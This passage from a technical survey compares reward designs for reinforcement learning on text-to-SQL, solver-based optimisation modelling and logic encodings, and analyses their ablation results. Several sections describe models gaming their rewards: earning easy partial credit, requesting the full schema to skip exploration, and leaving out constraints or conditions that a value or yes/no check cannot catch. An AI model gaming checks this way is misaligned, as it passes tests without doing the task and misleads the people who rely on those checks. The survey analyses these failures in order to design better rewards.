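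*Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the values within each row and then sorts the rows, without removing duplicates. *DualSQL* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) looks for an arrangement of the columns that makes the two results match. It also compares the order of the rows if the reference query contains `ORDER BY`.

| Difference from the reference result | BIRD's check | Sorting each row | Rearranging columns |
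|---|---|---|---|
| Extra duplicate rows | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Wrong order, when the question asks for one | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Columns in a different order | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

Accepting any column order can cause errors too. If a question asks for the home and away scores of each match, both of the newer checks accept a query that swaps them.

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice, once with BIRD's check as the reward and once with their own check. They scored both versions on BIRD's development set, which most text-to-SQL studies use. It has about 1,530 questions, so one percentage point is about 15 questions.

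| Check used as the reward | Score by BIRD's check | Score by the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD's check | 69.2% | 63.7% |
| Stricter check | 69.6% | 66.7% |

The 0.4-point difference on BIRD's check is too small to mean much, but the 3-point difference on the stricter check is more convincing. The model trained with BIRD's check did poorly on questions that need `DISTINCT` or `ORDER BY`, where that check misses errors. The stricter reward improved results on these questions without lowering the official score.

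### Rewards based mainly on execution

Yao and colleagues use the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the rows match} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the query runs but the rows differ} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) later reused it. They call it execution-only, although it gives a little credit to any query that runs.

*SQL-R1* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) adds up separate scores for the response format, whether the query runs, and whether it returns the right rows. A right answer also earns up to 1.5 points based on length.

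| Result | Format | Runs | Rows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right rows | +1 | +2 | +3 | 6, plus length |
| Wrong rows | +1 | +2 | −3 | 0 |
| Doesn't run | +1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong format | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The main difference between this reward and that of Yao and colleagues is the length bonus. The scores look very different, but only their relative spacing matters in GRPO. A query with the wrong rows is one-seventh of the way from the bottom score to 6, or 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is close to the 0.1 in their simpler reward.

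Ma and colleagues tested each part of the reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, which scored 58.2% on BIRD before training and 63.1% after training with the full reward. Removing the format score lowered the result to 60.4%, removing the score for queries that run lowered it to 60.7%, and removing the length bonus lowered it to 61.0%. Removing the score for the rows lowered it only to 62.4%.

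The researchers removed the main score for the rows, but a query still earned the length bonus only if its rows were right. The reward therefore still separated right queries from wrong ones, and GRPO can scale up even a small bonus like this one. Because the experiment doesn't test training without a check on the answer, it doesn't show that checking the rows hardly matters.

### Credit for resembling the reference query

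Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, make the reward less sparse by adding several kinds of partial credit:

$$R = 3R_{\text{rows}} + 2R_{\text{judge}} + R_{\text{runs}} + R_{\text{schema}} + R_{\text{words}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The judge is a language model that compares a wrong query with the reference. The schema term measures overlap in tables and columns, and the word term measures overlap in pairs of adjacent words. Both compute overlap as *ToolRL* does for tool names.

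The next table applies these two terms to the `orders` example. It adds a query that is identical to the reference except that it has `<` instead of `>`, so the query returns Rome and Oslo.

| Query | Correct? | Right rows? | Schema overlap | Word-pair overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX query | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| COUNT query | No | Yes | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Reference with `<` | No | No | 1.00 | 0.60 |

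Word-pair overlap is a poor guide here because the query with the reversed sign scores three times as high as the correct MAX query. Schema overlap is more useful because it can detect an error that execution match misses. The COUNT query loses credit for not using the `amount` column.

Pourreza and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model with different combinations and tested it on BIRD.

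| Reward | BIRD |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 58.7% |
| Rows only | 62.3% |
| Rows and running | 62.8% |
| Rows, running and schema | 63.1% |
| Rows, running, schema and words | 63.8% |
| Judge only | 63.8% |
| All of them | 64.0% |

The full reward beat the rows-only reward by 1.7 points, or 26 questions. Each added part contributed 4 to 10 questions, too few to tell which parts helped.

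Other rewards compare the queries without running them. *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a reward of $1/(x+1)$, where $x$ is the number of changes in wording between the model's query and the reference, as counted by a language model. The paper calls this reward "execution-based", but the reward would penalise the MAX query for its wording.

*Graph-Reward-SQL* represents queries as graphs and uses a trained model to score how well they match. A second model scores the named subqueries inside a longer query. This approach avoids repeated database calls and uses less GPU memory than a large judge model, and the paper reports gains on both Spider and BIRD. A graph comparison could detect that the COUNT query does something different from the reference. It could also give a lower score to the MAX query, which has the same meaning as the reference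 but a different structure.

### Credit for returning part of the answer

Papicchio and colleagues base partial credit on the rows instead of the query. They combine the share of returned cells that belong in the reference result, the share of reference cells that the query returns, and how closely the row counts match. If the MAX query also returned each city's largest order, half of its cells would be unwanted, but it would include every cell of the right answer. It would therefore get partial credit, while execution match would give it 0.

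Their best version for small models is a gated reward. If $Q$ is the combined score for the rows, then

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the query doesn't run} \\ 0.1 & \text{if it runs, the format is right, and } Q \le 0.1 \\ Q & \text{if it runs and } Q > 0.1 \end{cases}$$

They compared it with four other rewards on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using the same training data for each. The scores use their stricter check, so they can't be compared directly with BIRD scores from other studies.

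| Reward | BIRD | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.0% | 61.9% |
| Right rows or nothing, plus format | 54.5% | 64.5% |
| 1 for right rows, 0.1 for running (*Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*) | 56.3% | 67.7% |
| Sum of format, running, rows and length (*SQL-R1*) | 57.0% | 66.9% |
| Partial credit for rows, plus format | 55.8% | 68.5% |
| Gated partial credit for rows | 59.6% | 68.7% |

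This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing the reward families under equal conditions. It leaves out the composite reward from *Reasoning-SQL* and graph matching, so it can't show which family is best overall. It also seems to include only one training run per reward, and the reported variation comes from repeating the test.

Most of the improvement in the six-benchmark average came from simple partial credit. Giving 0.1 to any query that runs raised the average by 3.2 points over rewarding only queries that return the right rows, and the gated reward added one more point. The gated reward had a clearer lead on BIRD.

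The gated reward's benefit disappeared in larger models. At 14 billion parameters, it did worse than the all-or-nothing reward for correct rows. The best 8- and 14-billion-parameter models used the all-or-nothing reward and divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group. They scored 58.8% and 61.3% on BIRD, with the 8-billion-parameter model slightly behind the 4-billion-parameter model trained with the gated reward.

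Several other studies report gains from finer credit, each for its own method. *SQL-ASTRA* gives credit for partly correct columns after each query an agent runs, and reports a 5% gain on BIRD over GRPO with a 0/1 reward. *Reward-SQL* (Zhang et al., 2025) uses a trained model to score the intermediate steps of a query. The query-writing model reached 63.2% after SFT, 62.6% after GRPO with a reward for the final result alone, and 66.0% when the reward also included the step scores. In *ReEx-SQL* (2025), removing any part of a combined reward lowered accuracy, and removing the execution part lowered it most.

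### Rare successes against shortcuts

Yao and colleagues argue for the simpler reward because partial credit can encourage shortcuts and make training less stable. They report that finer rewards made their models "lazy", so that they earned easy partial credit instead of writing a correct query, but give no figures for this.

They also compare their 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 66.5% on BIRD, with the one from *Reasoning-SQL*, for which they give a score of 64.2%. But the 64.2% comes from an untrained model that Pourreza and colleagues prompted with examples of reasoning. The trained 14-billion-parameter model in *Reasoning-SQL* scored 65.3%, which reduces the lead to 1.2 points. The two studies also filtered their training data differently, so this comparison is weak evidence about the rewards.

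The argument for partial credit is that a model seldom writes a fully correct query early in training. This is less true of BIRD than of many tasks, since the 7-billion-parameter model in *Reasoning-SQL* already scored 58.7% before training. When Chen and colleagues prepared their training data, they removed 2,715 questions (about 41% of the initial set) that an 8-billion-parameter model had solved in all 16 attempts. They also removed 466 that the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved in 32 attempts, but they don't report how many the smaller model never solved.

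In many zero-variance groups on BIRD, every query is therefore correct, so partial credit for failures can't help. Such groups should be even more common for the strongest models, which now score in the mid-80s on BIRD according to Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*.

Credit for resembling the reference could even do harm when every query in a group is correct. The queries still differ in wording, so the update trains the model to copy the reference's style. In the experiments of Pourreza and colleagues, adding the word term raised word-pair overlap by 3.9 points but accuracy by only 0.7. Credit based on the returned rows avoids this problem because every query with the right rows gets the same score. It seems to be the better kind of partial credit, at least for small models.

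### Schema credit for an agent that explores

Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST-SQL*, study a harder version of the task, in which the model has to discover the schema by querying the database. The model explores, proposes the tables and columns it needs, and then writes and submits a query. The main reward is 1 for the right rows, 0.2 for a query that runs but returns the wrong rows, and 0.1 for following the procedure.

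They tested several ways of also rewarding the proposed schema. In most versions, this reward affects only the steps up to the proposal, so it doesn't reinforce the SQL that follows.

| Reward for the proposed schema | BIRD |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Added to the final reward for all steps | 58.7% |
| Separate, for an exact schema even if the query fails | 52.7% |
| Separate, for an exact schema if the rows are right | 64.5% |
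| Separate, graded, if the rows are right | 64.0% |

Rewarding the schema regardless of the query's result was worse than not rewarding it at all, and led to more redundant exploration. Raising the weight of the separate schema reward from 0.25 to 0.375 reduced accuracy from 64.5% to 54.2%, because the model kept exploring instead of writing the query.

The best version gives no schema credit to failed queries, so it doesn't help when every query in a group fails. Its benefit must come from something else, probably the separate credit for exploration. Switching between exact and graded schema scores changed the result by only half a point.

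When Jian and colleagues skipped SFT, their 4-billion-parameter model also learned a shortcut. It requested every table and column in its first turn, which gave it the full schema without real exploration. It scored 59.9%, compared with 64.9% when SFT came first.

### Errors that a reward cannot detect

Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, propose judging a reward by which kinds of error it detects. For a reward $R$ and an error type $e$, they define its sensitivity as

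$$S(R, e) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ absent}]\,\right|$$

They prove that if this sensitivity is zero, queries with the error get the same average advantage as queries without it, so training does not directly tend to remove the error. The idea is sound, and the *DualSQL* experiment is a real example, in which a check that did not detect missing `DISTINCT` clauses left the model weak at using them. But the sensitivity is an absolute value, so a reward that favours an error can have the same sensitivity as one that discourages it.

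Some of their examples of undetectable errors are less convincing. In one, the question asks for the number of female students, and the model unnecessarily joins the `students` table to tables of enrolments and courses. They assume the count stays the same. But such a join normally produces one row per enrolment, so the query would count a student taking three courses three times unless it removes duplicates, and execution match would catch the inflated count.

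The schema term in *Reasoning-SQL* would detect this join even if the count were right, because only one of the three tables appears in the reference query. But Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues rate schema credit as no more sensitive to join errors than plain execution.

They also conclude that execution match can't detect evidence violations, in which a query ignores a hint supplied with the question. But in one system they analysed, about 91% of the queries flagged for this error returned the wrong rows, so execution match would reject them.

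Unnecessary joins are a better example. In the most accurate system, an automatic detector flagged 5.1% of queries for them, and about 45% of those, or roughly 2.3% of all queries, still returned the right rows on the test data. These queries may be slow or may break if the database changes.

Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues propose adding such detectors to the reward. They estimate a sensitivity to join errors of 0.87 for this reward, compared with 0.31 for execution alone, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.31 is an estimated difference between average rewards, while the 0.87 is the detector's precision, which is the share of flagged queries that are wrong.

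Applying their definition to the reward in their simulation gives a much smaller advantage. That reward puts half its weight on execution and a quarter on a join detector. In the simulation, the sensitivity of execution alone to join errors is about 0.22, so with a perfect detector the combined reward has a sensitivity of

$$0.5 \times 0.22 + 0.25 = 0.36$$

The simulation adjusts two probabilities, one for join errors and one for errors in the query's conditions, rather than training a language model. When join errors never changed the rows, a reward based on execution alone left their rate at 20% after 2,000 steps. When 30% of join errors changed the rows, the rate fell to 5.4% by step 500, compared with 2.1% when the reward included perfect detectors.

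A single probability controls all the join errors in the simulation, so learning to avoid the detectable ones also removes the rest. A language model might generalise similarly, in which case execution match would reduce some errors that it can't detect. The simulation can't show how often this happens.

The evidence from real systems is also weak. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues compared two prompted systems, neither trained with reinforcement learning, and checked whether the errors with higher sensitivity had fallen more in the better system. The rank correlation was 0.95 for four error types, but −0.05 when they included a fifth. They treat this comparison as only descriptive and base their causal claims on the simulation.

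The proposal may still be worth testing, because the detectors that need no language model take only about 30 milliseconds per query. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues estimate that these detectors would catch 45% to 60% of errors in meaning and add about 60% to the time spent computing rewards.

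## Running an optimisation model through a solver

When a language model turns a word problem into an optimisation model, it writes a formulation and the code that passes it to a solver. A stored formulation is a poor reference for this output, because two correct formulations may not share a single variable or constraint. Take the bag from earlier, which holds a weight of 7. The usual formulation has a 0/1 variable for each item and a constraint on the total weight. Another correct one has a 0/1 variable for each packing that fits, namely A, B, C, and A with B:

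$$\text{maximise } 4p_A + 5p_B + 6p_C + 9p_{AB} \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_A + p_B + p_C + p_{AB} \le 1$$

A solver returns 9 for both. Researchers therefore run the code and compare the solver's value with a stored one.

### From code to a verdict

The checker that Guan and colleagues use works in four steps.

1. A parser extracts the code from the response. A response without exactly one code block in the right place fails.
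2. A sandbox, which isolates the code from the rest of the system, runs it for at most 10 seconds with 2 GB of memory. The code builds the formulation and calls the solver.
3. The program reads the solver's status and the value of the objective. The status may be optimal, infeasible (nothing satisfies all the constraints) or unbounded (the objective can improve without limit).
4. The program compares the result with the stored one. A number must come with an optimal status and lie within a tolerance. If the stored result is "infeasible", the status must match.

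A status of "optimal" only means that the solver found the best solution to the formulation it received. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report from the AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, gives an example of routing eight traffic demands through an optical network. The goal is to occupy as few wavelength-kilometres as possible, so two demands that share a wavelength on a 290-km link use 290, not 580. GPT-5.6 Sol instead wrote an objective that added up the path lengths of all the demands. The solver found an optimal value of 3,680 for this objective, and only comparison with the correct reference answer, 2,820, exposed the error.

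Solvers work with rounded numbers, so the comparison needs a tolerance. The studies' tolerances differ by a factor of almost 30,000. The table shows their training rules applied to the optical network.

| Study | Largest error accepted for a reference of 2,820 |
|---|---|
| *PEARL* | 0.001 |
| *SLAI T-Rex-V2* | 0.003 |
| *Solver-Informed RL* | 0.01 |
| Guan and colleagues | 0.28 |
| *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* | 28.2 |

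If a forgotten constraint changes the value by half a percent, the loosest rule still gives full credit. In testing, Guan and colleagues allow a 5% error, so they would accept any value from 2,679 to 2,961 here. The first three studies in the table allow about 0.003 in testing, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of Guan and colleagues.

The stored value usually comes from a solver too, so an error in the formulation behind it can make it wrong. Guan and colleagues ran the reference programs of an existing dataset to get their training answers. They also corrected several answers in one of the test benchmarks because the original programs were wrong.

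For new problems, *Solver-Informed RL* had a language model answer in ten different roles, then held a vote that counted agreement on the value and on the formulation's structure, such as the number of 0/1 variables. In a test with five attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model, counting structure as well as value raised the share of correct answers from 42.2% to 45.0%.

The Shenzhen team generated each problem together with a formulation and solved the formulation to get the reference value. They kept the problem for training only if a model or a person who saw just the text wrote code that gave the same value. This is a better safeguard against text that doesn't match its formulation, though the formulation and the code could still contain the same misunderstanding.

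### A wrong formulation with the right value

A formulation can omit a rule stated in the problem and still return the right value, as the earlier one did without the limit of one of each item, so the error can go unnoticed. Suppose item C is a camera and item A is its battery, and the problem states that the camera may go in the bag only with the battery. A correct formulation adds the constraint $c \le a$. If the model omits it, the camera can go in alone, which is worth 6. But A and B together are worth 9, so the solver returns 9 with or without the constraint.

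The value can't reveal this error, because the forbidden packing isn't the best one. Leaving out a constraint changes the value only if that constraint rules out every solution that would otherwise be best. *PEARL* calls agreement on the value a practical proxy, "not a certificate of semantic correctness".

Guan and colleagues had annotators examine the errors in 516 samples before and after training on this proxy.

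| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 51.6% | 63.4% |
| Wrong variables | 6.6% | 0.8% |
| Coding error | 10.9% | 7.2% |
| Wrong constraints | 18.0% | 16.1% |
| Wrong objective | 13.0% | 12.6% |

Training almost eliminated errors in the variables, such as allowing fractions where only whole numbers make sense, but it barely reduced errors in the constraints. The bag example suggests one reason, although constraints may also be harder to learn.

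The true rate of constraint errors may be higher, because in a separate rating from the same analysis, annotators judged the constraints in the code correct in 59.7% of samples after training. That is less than the 63.4% counted as fully correct, so some "fully correct" answers had faulty constraints unless the two ratings used different standards.

### Credit for running, and a bonus for harder techniques

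*Solver-Informed RL* (SIRL) was an early attempt to train on solver results. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 synthetic problems, without SFT first. A response received 0.5 for the right format, 1 for code that runs, and 2 for the right value.

In a second stage, a response with the right value earned a bonus of 1 if its formulation went beyond ordinary linear programming. This can be necessary, as in a test problem where each of four machines has a fixed cost for switching it on. A formulation can include that cost by adding a 0/1 variable $y$ for each machine and a constraint such as $x \le 900y$, which forces production $x$ to zero unless the machine is on. The program detects such techniques in the LP file, a standard text file that lists the variables, objective and constraints.

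The bonus also rewards complexity that a problem doesn't need. When it applied throughout training, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 92.2% on NL4OPT, an easy benchmark, but rose from 26.9% to 31.1% on OptMATH, the hardest. Adding the bonus only in the second stage gave 96.3% on NL4OPT, 29.0% on OptMATH, and the best results on the three other benchmarks.

SIRL also changes the penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the model, applying it to the formulation and the code but not to the reasoning before them. This is meant to let the model explore different ways to understand a problem while still writing valid code. The table gives the share of answers with the right value, followed by the share of programs that ran.

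| Where the penalty applies | MAMO Complex | IndustryOR | OptMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation and code | 62.1% / 97.2% | 33.0% / 96.0% | 29.0% / 88.1% |
| Whole response | 58.3% / 97.6% | 30.0% / 95.0% | 26.9% / 89.1% |
| Nowhere | 57.8% / 94.8% | 29.0% / 87.0% | 27.5% / 72.5% |

Without any penalty, many more programs failed. On the machine problem, for example, the model multiplied each fixed cost by the condition `x > 0`, which the interface of the commercial solver Gurobi rejects. The evidence for exempting the reasoning from the penalty is weaker. Doing so solved 8 more problems out of 211, 3 more out of 100 and 4 more out of 193 than penalising the whole response.

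SIRL uses the REINFORCE++ algorithm, which compares each rollout with the whole batch instead of its group. A group whose rollouts are all wrong therefore still affects the update, so results with SIRL's reward may not carry over to GRPO.

### Training on answers alone

Guan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using GRPO, with their 0/1 reward for the solver's result plus up to 1 point for the format. They also trained the same starting model using SFT on worked solutions. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model scored 59.4% after SFT and 60.5% after reinforcement learning, so training on answers alone worked at least as well as training on worked solutions.

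It is less clear how much the model learned. In the main comparison, the untrained model scored 42.3%, which implies a gain of 18 points. But in a separate test of whether reasoning before writing code helps, the untrained model averaged 56.6% when it reasoned first. Compared with that score, reinforcement learning added only about 4 points. The rest of the apparent gain may come from getting the model to reason first and follow the format.

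### Letting the model see the solver's output

Human modellers rarely get a formulation right the first time, so they run it, read the errors and revise. In *PEARL*, the language model can do the same, with up to seven runs before its final answer. It receives whatever the code prints, including error messages and solver results, but not whether the value matches the reference.

The reward depends mostly on the final answer. The right value earns 1, a readable final program earns 0.2, and using the code tool earns 0.1, whether or not the run succeeds. The model gets the 0.1 only once, so it has no direct incentive to call the tool needlessly.

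Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 22.2% over eight benchmarks when it answered in one response. Access to the tool raised this to 36.3%, and training with the tool raised it to 69.7%. Training mostly fixed programs that crashed or that the checker couldn't read. Wrong values made up a larger share of the remaining failures, and error messages do little to explain them.

The researchers also retrained SIRL on PEARL's problems, using the same 7-billion-parameter model for both. PEARL averaged 67.9% and SIRL 57.2%. This comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because PEARL can also revise its code during the test. Revising takes more computation. The 4-billion-parameter version of PEARL generated about 9,900 tokens per problem, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 generated about 1,500 when answering directly.

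### Problems that the model writes for itself

All these methods need problems with answers. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* introduces OPT-Zero, in which one 8-billion-parameter model writes its own. In one role, the model writes a word problem along with a formulation and code. In the other, it is given only the word problem and must produce its own formulation and code.

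Running a solver separately on the invented formulation gives the reference value. The problem writer gets no reward if the formulation has no optimal solution. Otherwise, the reward is higher if the accompanying code produces the reference value and if the constraints link many variables, since models learn little from a problem made of unrelated parts.

The reference could still be wrong for the text, because the model may describe one problem in words and formalise another. OPT-Zero reduces this risk by having the model attempt each new problem several times and discarding those it never solves, although this also removes problems that are merely too hard. It also discards problems the model always solves, which leaves those likely to give mixed results.

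After 15 rounds, the model averaged 81.6% over six benchmarks. A related 8-billion-parameter model without this training scored 59.9%, and the best model trained on outside data scored 83.9%.

### How much a wrong value should earn

OPT-Zero's usual reward for solving problems gives partial credit to the code, as described earlier, and separate credit to the written formulation. Replacing it with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for anything else lowered the average from 81.6% to 68.0%, and the score on MAMO's complex problems from 58.6% to 24.3%. The change removed both kinds of credit, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

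*MiniOpt* (Zhao, Di and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect with a 3-billion-parameter model. Its reward gives 2 for the right value, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for code that fails. It also gives points for the format and for including five headings, such as "Variables" and "Constraints", without checking what is under them. Replacing all this with a reward for the final answer lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 59.7% to 58.0%. The score on MAMO's complex problems fell by 8.5 points, but one extra success on a benchmark of only 18 problems offset part of that loss in the average.

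The starting points may explain the difference. OPT-Zero trains a base model without SFT, and that model presumably writes few working programs at first. Zhao and colleagues begin with SFT and then use easy problems, so a reward for the answer alone is less sparse.

The studies' rewards look very different, but they can be compared by rescaling each one so that code that fails gets 0 and the right value gets 1. The rewards in the table are for outputs in the right format.

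| Study | Code fails | Wrong value | Right value | Wrong value, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *PEARL* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.13 |
| *SLAI T-Rex-V2* | −0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 |
| *Solver-Informed RL*, first stage | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.33 |

### Failure tiers and missing verdicts

The Shenzhen team's reward distinguishes several kinds of failure and gives no score when the result provides too little information about the formulation.

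| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Right value | 1 |
| Wrong value | 0 |
| Infeasible or empty model, or no code found | −0.1 |
| Syntax error or unfinished code | −0.15 |
| Solver runs for more than 120 seconds | Excluded |
| Response reaches the length limit | Excluded |
| Formulation too large for the solver licence, and a second solver also fails | Excluded |
| Second solver can't handle the type of formula | Excluded |

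The training program leaves the excluded rollouts out of the group's mean and gives them no advantage, because a correct formulation can also take too long or exceed a size limit. Oddly, the tiers give a response with no code a higher score than one whose code has a syntax error.

Suppose none of a group's eight rollouts is right. Three return a wrong value, two are infeasible, two have syntax errors and one times out. The mean over the seven scored rollouts is

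$$\frac{3 \times 0 + 2 \times (-0.1) + 2 \times (-0.15)}{7} \approx -0.071$$

The team subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives these advantages:

| Result | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 0 | +0.071 |
| Infeasible | −0.1 | −0.029 |
| Syntax error | −0.15 | −0.079 |
| Timeout | Excluded | None |

A 0/1 reward would give this group zero variance. With the tiered reward, the model learns to prefer code that runs, but the update also reinforces three wrong formulations. The advantage of a wrong value is small, at 0.071, but dividing by the standard deviation would raise it to 1.10.

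The example also shows why the timeout needs special treatment. Scoring it 0 would give it a positive advantage and encourage slow formulations, while scoring it −0.15 would discourage a formulation that might be correct. Excluding it avoids both errors, but then the reward doesn't discourage needlessly slow or large formulations.

The team trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first with SFT and then with GRPO, and tested different rewards on 93 hard problems with eight attempts at each.

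| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.88% | 46.24% |
| Right or wrong (0/1) | 25.54% | 47.31% |
| Failure tiers | 34.40% | 49.46% |
| Failure tiers and exclusions | 35.89% | 51.61% |

The tiers raised pass@1 by almost 9 points but pass@8 by only two problems, from 44 to 46. They mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The exclusions added another two problems to pass@8 and 1.5 points to pass@1, a difference small enough to be noise. In *PEARL*, filtering out truncated or badly formatted attempts brought no benefit and sometimes slightly lowered the score, which is some reason to doubt that the exclusions helped here.

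The SFT stage lowered pass@1 from 26.9% to 18.8%, yet the model that went through it ended up beating one trained with reinforcement learning alone by 2 points on pass@1 and 7.5 points on pass@8. The two training schedules also differed, so SFT may not explain the whole gain.

On the full benchmark of 131 problems, the finished model scored 50.9%, compared with 45.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 44.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. But giving the untrained model a tool for running and revising code raised its score on the hard problems to 40.9%, higher than training achieved without the tool. Seeing the solver's output also helped a lot in *PEARL*.

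### Three remedies that did not beat the baseline

Failure tiers don't help if all the rollouts in a group fail in the same way or all succeed. The Shenzhen team tried three further remedies for these groups, in runs of 200 updates without SFT.

- *Downsampling* gives a prompt two rollouts instead of eight if the model got every attempt right last time. Other prompts receive the spare rollouts, up to 16 each.
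- *Replay* stores a correct solution for each prompt. If all the new rollouts are wrong, the stored solution replaces one of them.
- A *virtual reward* of 0.1 replaces the group's mean when no rollout is right. Scores of 0, −0.1 and −0.15 then give advantages of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.25, so the update discourages every failure.

The team tested the models on 177 separate problems, each with two modelling interfaces, which makes 354 test items.

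| Method | Best score | Final score | Average response at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2,729 tokens |
| Downsampling | 49.2% | 48.9% | 2,129 tokens |
| Replay | 49.7% | 42.7% | 3,118 tokens |
| Virtual reward | 47.2% | 44.4% | 6,247 tokens |

None of the remedies beat the baseline's best score, but the test was too noisy to rank methods this close. Before any training, the same model scored between 33.9% and 40.1% in the four runs. The team attributes this spread to tiny numerical differences between runs, which can change which parts of the network process a token.

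The remedies for all-wrong groups also had few such groups to act on. The replay run had only 453 among its 6,400 groups, or 7%, far below the share that Nie and colleagues logged on GSM8K. Replay did help with the hard training prompts. Near the end of training, 37.8% of the model's own attempts at them were correct, compared with 4.4% for the baseline. But the improvement didn't carry over to new problems, and the final score fell well below the peak.

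The virtual reward resembles the fixed baseline that worked well for Nie and colleagues. The virtual reward was slightly ahead after 80 to 90 updates, but then the responses became longer and more random. The team attributes this to the update pushing the model away from its failures without giving it a right answer to move towards. The update also spreads the penalty over the whole response, so each token in a long failed response is penalised less.

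### Time limits, licences and interfaces

A solver reward can require a lot of solver time. Guan and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 3,000 problems, or 24,000 solver runs. With their limit of 10 seconds per run, these take at most 67 hours in total, and many can run in parallel. The two GRPO stages of *SLAI T-Rex-V2* involved about 102,000 rollouts with a 120-second limit, which would take at most about 3,400 hours of solver time.

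A short time limit keeps training fast but rejects some correct formulations, since two formulations of the same problem can take very different times to solve. OPT-Zero allows 60 seconds. The Shenzhen team also tested reusing each batch of rollouts for up to four updates, re-estimating the advantages as the model changes. This reduced the number of new rollouts by 75% with no loss of accuracy.

The team's local Gurobi licence also limited formulations to 2,000 variables or constraints. The program retried larger ones, up to 20,000 variables or constraints, with the open-source solver HiGHS for up to 60 seconds. Even so, 11% of the final model's validation responses were oversized formulations. Zhao and colleagues avoid licensing costs by using Pyomo, an open-source modelling language that works with many solvers.

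A model's score can also depend heavily on the interface. *PEARL* reports that the published 7-billion-parameter SIRL model averaged 36.8% with Pyomo and 66.8% with Gurobi's own interface, which it had used in training. Much of what looks like weak modelling may therefore be unfamiliarity with the commands.

Guan and colleagues tested this more directly by training models to write code for Gurobi and then asking them to write it for another solver, OR-Tools. The averages are taken over their five benchmarks.

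| Training | Score with OR-Tools |
|---|---|
| None | 38.5% |
| SFT on Gurobi programs | 3.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with Gurobi | 52.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with OR-Tools | 51.9% |

After SFT, the model could hardly use OR-Tools. After reinforcement learning with Gurobi, it did as well as a model trained with OR-Tools, so most of what it learned doesn't seem to depend on the solver.

Reinforcement learning can't start if the model doesn't know the solver's interface at all. With the commercial solver COPT, the untrained model scored 0% on every benchmark, so almost every group of sampled answers would be all wrong. Guan and colleagues used a language model to translate 100 Gurobi programs into COPT code and kept only the translations that gave the right result. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples raised the average score to 56.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it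 to 60.8%.

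## Solver rewards for logic programs and planning specifications

In logic tasks, the language model translates a problem into facts and rules, called an *encoding*, and a reasoning engine derives the answer. This resembles writing an optimisation model for a solver, except that the answer is often true, false or one of a few options. A wrong encoding of a yes-or-no question therefore often gives the right answer by chance, which a wrong optimisation model rarely does when the answer is a number.

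### How often a wrong encoding gets lucky

Suppose half of the model's encodings of yes-or-no questions are wrong, and the wrong ones give random answers. The correct encodings always earn the reward, and half of the wrong ones earn it by chance. So 75% of all the encodings earn the reward, and a third of those are wrong.

More generally, if a share $w$ of encodings is wrong and there are $n$ equally likely answers, the share of rewarded encodings that are wrong is

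$$\frac{w/n}{(1-w) + w/n}$$

| Wrong encodings | 2 possible answers | 5 possible answers | 1,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 82% | 64% | 0.9% |

The problem is worst early in training, when most encodings are wrong and so most of the rewarded ones are too.

When a puzzle has two possible answers, a right encoding earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.5 on average by luck, so training still favours right encodings, though with a weaker and noisier signal. A shortcut that earns more than careful work is more dangerous. Suppose that in 80% of the training puzzles, the question is whether some conditions can all hold and the answer is "yes". An encoding that leaves out most of the conditions nearly always gives "yes", so it earns about 0.8 on average. The careful model in the example above earns 0.75, so training would teach the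 model to leave out conditions.

### A separate reward for the encoding

In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) reward the encoding as well as the answer. Their training puzzles are logical formulas that a language model has put into words, with one sentence for each part of the formula. The task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold together.

One puzzle is about experiments by three scientists. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ mean that Anna, Ben and Clara succeed in one particular experiment each. The conditions are:

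1. $c$ or not $a$
2. $c$ or not $b$
3. not $c$ or not $b$
4. $c$ or $b$

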